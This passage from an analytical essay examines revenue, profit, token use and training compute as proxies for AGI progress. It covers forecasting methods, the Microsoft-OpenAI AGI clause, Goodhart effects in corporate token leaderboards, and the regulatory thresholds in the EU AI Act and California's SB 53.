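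The last row follows the kind of slowdown that You and Bye say is natural to expect as an industry matures. Revenue reaches $243 billion in the first year in both this row and the threefold row, but it reaches $10 trillion ten years later in this one. A forecaster who predicts 2027 revenue perfectly could therefore still be wrong by a decade about when it reaches $10 trillion. The choice between $1 trillion and $10 trillion hardly matters on Larsen's trend, but with this slowdown it matters more than anything else.

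### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

Growth depends on how good the models are, so a forecaster can try to predict revenue from capability rather than from the calendar. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this as one of three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder. That is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method has four steps:

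1. Fit a curve that relates the leading company's annualised revenue to ECI, Epoch AI's capability score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
2. Guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has just built an Automated Coder.
3. Use the curve to find the ECI score that goes with that revenue.
4. Use the rest of the group's model, which projects compute, algorithms and AI's own contribution to research, to find when the best AI reaches that score.

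In symbols:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

If, for illustration, the Automated Coder arrives when revenue reaches $1 trillion, ECI would have to rise 16.4 points for revenue to grow that much from $81 billion. The AI Futures Project estimated that ECI grows 15 points a year, so this would take 1.1 years, the same as on Larsen's trend. However, the forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 points, the same increase takes 21 points, or 1.4 years.

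Unlike an extrapolation over time, a forecast based on ECI can account for things that speed up or slow down AI progress. If AI speeds up research and ECI rises by 20 points a year, gaining the 21 points takes just over a year. If data centre construction stalls and ECI rises by 10 points a year, it takes 2.1 years.

But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on how much compute a lab gives to customers and on its profit margins, and that revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI even if those stayed constant. ECI's scale also depends on the curve Epoch AI chose for the index, and a different choice might turn a straight-line relationship into a bent one. One reader of the project's post pointed out that if enough labs are close to the frontier, competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

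The forecasters seem to share some of these doubts, since they gave revenue less weight than coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They find it easier to match an Automated Coder to a level of uplift than to a level of revenue. According to a reader who quoted the project's website, Kokotajlo's version gave uplift 49.9% of the weight, which leaves about half for revenue and time horizon together.

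Time horizon is the length of coding task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI Futures Project's original model, presented in *AI Futures Model* (2025), relied on it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that model for depending too heavily on one assumption about whether the growth of time horizons is speeding up. Changing that assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

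For comparison, the simplest version of the uplift method uses three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed-up multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

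### Why the agreement of three methods is weak evidence

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the methods are far from independent.

The same people chose the inputs to all three estimates. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, although Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model first, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The revenue estimate is particularly open to this bias, since nobody has observed how much a company earns when it builds an Automated Coder. At sixfold annual growth, guessing $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion makes the estimated date about seven months later.

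The three methods also have most of their steps in common. Each one sets only the level of capability that the Automated Coder requires, and all three then use the same model to estimate when AI will reach that level. If that model is wrong about compute or algorithms, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Revenue and uplift have not moved together in practice either. The AI Futures Project has been grading *AI 2027* against events, and found that uplift was well behind the scenario and progressing much more slowly, relative to it, than the other measures. A participant in the grading wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

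The forecasters also disagreed with one another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

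### Low revenue as evidence of missing capability

Revenue can also support the opposite conclusion. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that the labs' revenue was tiny compared with what AGI would earn, so their models must be missing something important. (Patel hosts the podcast on which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis discussed the labs' compute.)

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total. If AI could do their jobs, Patel reasoned, companies would gladly spend trillions on tokens. The usual explanation for why they don't is that new technology takes time to spread, which Patel calls "cope". A skilled immigrant can start a new job almost immediately. An AI with human-level ability should be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy would know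 what every other copy could do. Patel thinks models are held back by their inability to keep learning on the job.

Patel put the gap between revenue and wages at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. That seems too large even for December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion, so if knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the factor was about 1,000. By the autumn of 2026 the combined run rate was about $131 billion and the factor had fallen to about 230:

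| | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate | $30 billion | About $131 billion |
| Share of $30 trillion in wages | 0.1% | 0.44% |
| Wages divided by revenue | 1,000 | About 230 |

A 230-fold gap is still enormous, but wages are the wrong target because competition would push the price of AI labour well below the wages it replaces. If AI did all knowledge work at a tenth of the present cost, the labs would earn $3 trillion, about 23 times their current revenue. At a hundredth of the cost, they would earn $300 billion, which they could reach in 2027 while automating far less than all knowledge work. Low revenue is therefore weaker evidence that AI lacks capability than Patel suggests, although a shortage of customers willing to hand over whole jobs is quite good evidence.

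The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered an earlier version of Patel's case in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that even models that never learned on the job could transform the economy, because people would find ways to build around what they can do. Companies spend years training human employees, but almost nobody has put that kind of effort into an AI system. Waiting often makes sense because better models arrive every few months. If progress stalled, that effort would become worthwhile, and AI could spread faster.

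The events of 2026 support parts of both views. Once coding agents became good enough, companies quickly spent tens of billions of dollars on them, which fits Patel's claim that useful AI spreads quickly. The lack of a comparable product for other office workers also fits it. But Patel expected the labs to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. At threefold growth, their combined revenue would pass $200 billion in the spring of 2027, which seems to be about three years earlier than Patel expected.

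A passage in a Patel crosspost of the essay gives a reason to expect revenue to rise unevenly. In knowledge work, the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the median worker may earn surprisingly little, while one that matches the best could earn far more. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates from today's revenue would expect the large gains later than they come.

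Patel's timelines have since become much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### When the best models stay in-house

Revenue can only reflect models that a lab sells. According to dates from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, so its most capable model had no effect on sales for six weeks. A lab might delay a release much longer if the model is dangerous to release, or if using it for research is worth more than selling it.

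Suppose a lab waits six months before releasing each model, and its revenue grows sixfold a year. If the forecaster is right that the lab's revenue will be $1 trillion when customers can first buy AGI, it will be only about $410 billion when the lab first has AGI, and the forecaster will think AGI is still six months away.

This is an especially awkward problem for Larsen's argument because he defines AGI in terms of AI research, which happens inside the labs, while his $10 trillion comes from sales across the whole economy. A lab could automate its own research without selling anything. Doing so might even reduce revenue for a while, because chips used to run AI researchers can't also serve customers.

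Something like this divergence appeared in late 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the actual rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's figures implied.

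Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts much earlier. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

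METR's report, rather than revenue, was the biggest single influence on the new forecast. None of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues list uses revenue, but they also used their full model, which still includes the revenue method. If they had relied on revenue alone, they might well have moved their dates in the other direction, because Anthropic's growth had slowed to a pace of 2.4-fold a year between July and October.

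## What happens when a proxy becomes a threshold or a target

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have taken valuable rights away from Microsoft. They therefore had far more at stake than a forecaster who is wrong about how much a company will earn when it builds AGI. They needed a test for AGI that both could accept, and for part of that time they reportedly used profit.

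### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI built AGI. Their contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a Verge report copied on techyes.pages.dev. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

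OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a lot of power, but The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to The Information's account, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. Most of the $100 billion was probably for Microsoft, whose planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

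The test was whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI could have met it before making any profit. The $100 billion was a total with no reported deadline, not an annual amount. The common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit" is misleading because it leaves out these details. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and infers that the threshold could be many years away. That would follow if OpenAI had to have earned the profits already. Under the reported wording, OpenAI could have argued that its system was able to earn the money and that its losses had other causes. Somebody would have had to forecast the profits, so the test was harder to measure than it looks.

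In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it, as OpenAI (2025) explained. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced another set of terms, in which AGI no longer matters:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
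| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until AGI or 2030, whichever came first | No change announced |
| Cloud providers that can offer OpenAI's models to developers | Only Microsoft until AGI | Any |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, any formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and very large sums would have depended on its decision.

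### Why the companies wanted something to count

OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. At OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026, that would be about $10 billion a year. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. (Microsoft did have one reason to want an early finding. Until OpenAI declared AGI, any AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology had to stay within a compute limit.)

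With a definition as loose as "most economically valuable work", each company could have found experts to take its side. The Reuters column compares the problem with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a disaster in exchange for regular payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bonds covered. Since then, such bonds have increasingly used triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, companies that buy drug developers sometimes make part of the price depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

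A measurable trigger can still give the wrong result. An insurer whose payout depends on a wind gauge may get nothing if a storm flattens a town fifty miles from the gauge. Insurers often accept this risk because the alternative is years in court. But unlike an insurer, which can't control the wind, OpenAI could change its own profits. Microsoft could too, to some extent, because it supplied much of OpenAI's computing and could have delayed the profit trigger for AGI by charging more for it.

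An expert panel is harder to manipulate in this way, but using one makes the definition of AGI loose again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not publishing the panel's criteria or members. A drug regulator is a much better judge because it applies published standards and existed before the deal.

OpenAI has since said that it will avoid such clauses. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion to come later. Amazon could invest the $35 billion whenever it liked, but would have to do so if OpenAI moved to go public or reached a milestone that the public filing leaves out. Some reporters guessed that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire quotes Altman's reply to such speculation: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Amazon had invested the full amount by the end of July, according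 to a Financial Times report that Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* relays. Outsiders can't tell whether the milestone had anything to do with it.

### How profit can miss AGI

A company can earn $100 billion in profit without anything like AGI. Apple makes roughly that much every year, mostly from phones. OpenAI could reach that total by earning $10 billion a year for ten years from a good chatbot and a large advertising business.

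AGI could also take a long time to earn $100 billion in profit. Suppose an AI can do any office job, and serving its customers costs $900 billion a year. If its owner has no rivals, it might charge those customers $1.2 trillion a year and make $100 billion in profit in four months. Suppose instead that a second company has an equally good system. The two companies split the same customers, and competition lowers prices until their combined revenue is $910 billion a year. Each then makes $5 billion a year in profit and needs 20 years to reach $100 billion. The AI is identical in both cases, so the difference in profit comes from competition.

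If actual profits counted, the test would also give OpenAI an incentive to stop paying for research. Doing so would be one of the quickest ways to reach the contract's threshold for AGI, but it would make developing AGI less likely.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that measures tend to fail once people treat them as targets. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed a version of the problem in monetary policy in 1975. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, connects the law with companies that reward staff for using AI.

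The law holds when raising the measure is easier than doing what it is supposed to measure. Suppose one engineer uses 20 million tokens a week and finishes four features, while another uses 10 million and finishes two. Tokens are a decent measure of their work, because neither has any reason to use more than the work needs. Their employer then puts up a leaderboard of token use. The second engineer leaves an agent running overnight on no useful task and reaches 100 million tokens, still with two features, so the leaderboard ranks the less productive engineer first, with five times as many tokens as the other.

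Something similar happened at Meta and Amazon, where some employees gave bots useless work to climb the rankings. Meta's leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", covered more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and could easily have cost more than $100 million even with a discount.

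If Meta did pay Anthropic $100 million for those usage charges, Anthropic's formula would have converted them to $1.3 billion of run-rate revenue. A customer's leaderboard can therefore inflate the seller's sales, and an investor who looks only at the seller's figures can't detect this.

A measure can become a target without management setting one. A Meta employee built the leaderboard independently, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching it anyway. A senior vice-president eventually asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026).

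Salesforce set a target by showing its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 in total on two coding tools. The engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many of them worked out the average and aimed slightly above it, and some asked the tools for software unrelated to their jobs to reach that amount. If everyone aims slightly above the average, it keeps rising even if no one has more work to do.

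Some arguments for such targets are reasonable. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, dislikes the leaderboards but thinks most people won't change how they work without some incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said that the company's best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Developers tend to get such estimates wrong, but some heavy users are surely doing valuable work.

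Shopify, which had a token leaderboard before Meta did, seems to have avoided most of the waste. It renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building. If someone's spending suddenly jumps, software cuts them off until they confirm that they meant it. Shopify still finds token counts useful as a reason to look at someone's work. LeadDev recommends a more formal version, in which companies track quality alongside activity, including how often software changes fail and how much work people have to redo.

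### Inflating revenue and user counts

Cutting prices can be the easiest way for a lab to raise its revenue. Suppose a lab sells a million tokens for $1, and they cost it 60 cents to supply. If it halves the price and customers buy three times as many tokens, its revenue rises from $1 to $1.50, but its 40-cent profit becomes a 30-cent loss. The extra sales are real and customers benefit from them, but the growth isn't evidence of a better model.

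A supplier can also invest in its own customer. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026), and it owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, a little over half of that revenue, so OpenAI's customers and other investors must have paid much of the bill. OpenAI does use the computers, so these figures don't suggest that Microsoft was padding its sales. But an executive with a sales target could get closer to it by investing more in a customer like OpenAI.

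User counts are easy to inflate with free bundled accounts. Suppose a phone company with 40 million customers adds a free AI subscription to every contract. An AI company that counts registered accounts gains 40 million users. If only 2 million of them open the app in a typical week, a count of weekly active users rises by 2 million, which is much closer to actual use. But if the phone company then puts an AI summary above every text message, all 40 million could count as "active" without choosing to use AI. This example is invented, and reporters have documented padded user counts far less well than wasted tokens.

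### Legal thresholds

Laws use the same quantities for a different purpose, which is to decide which developers need supervision. The main examples are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025:

| Law | Quantity | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^23 operations, if the model can generate language | Counts as a general-purpose model |
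| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| EU AI Act | Business users | 10,000 registered in the EU | Presumed to have wide reach |
| EU AI Act | Individual users | No number | One factor in assessing systemic risk |
| SB 53 (as signed) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Counts as a frontier model |
| SB 53 (as signed) | Developer's revenue | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Heavier duties for frontier developers |

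The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, and the other European figures come from the Act itself. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and user numbers are among the criteria for doing so in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces.

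The business threshold is low. The number of Anthropic customers who each spend over $100,000 a year exceeds it, although they are spread around the world. Businesses also count toward the threshold if the model "has been made available" to them, whether or not they use it. Bundling a model free with another product could therefore take it past the threshold in a day.

SB 53 uses revenue because it is a fairly good sign of which developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, though it is a poor sign of danger. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties. But a developer can build advanced models before its revenue reaches the threshold. Anthropic's recognised revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so if the law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would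 have been exempt from the heavier duties while building some of the best models in the world. A lab that sold nothing and used its models only for research could remain exempt indefinitely.

### Why a rough measure can be enough for a regulator

A regulator only has to decide which models deserve a closer look, and it can correct mistakes afterwards. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and ten exceed a compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. The regulator examines those ten, clears the six harmless ones, and can still designate the fifth dangerous model if it learns about it. The threshold misclassifies seven models, but the regulator has 90 fewer to examine.

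Compute is also practical as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Until recently, a compute threshold was hard to evade because a developer that used much less compute usually got a worse model.

That is becoming less true as algorithms improve. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, apparently used too little compute to count as frontier models under SB 53 as signed. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models exceeded the threshold. A developer could also deliberately stop training just short of a threshold. The EU's guidelines close one loophole by counting a smaller model as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test.

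The European Commission lists the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review", and there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. The threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). More models pass 10^25 as training runs grow, which is a reason to raise it. But a higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models that are as capable as much larger ones. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. No single number of operations is likely to meet that standard for long, so the Commission will probably have to rely more on testing models and designating them individually.

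Even when these numbers work well as thresholds, they are much less useful for measuring benefit. A bridge can have a 40-tonne weight limit because a lorry's weight is a good guide to the danger it poses to the bridge, but nobody would use the weight to work out what the cargo is worth. A model trained with twice as many operations as another doesn't do twice as much good, and no later review will correct someone who assumes it does.

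User counts show the difference most clearly. A regulator can use them to estimate how many people a faulty model could harm, counting free and paying users equally. But an AI tutor that raises grades and one that lowers them can each have a million students. A regulator would be right to examine both, but the count wouldn't help a school choose between them.
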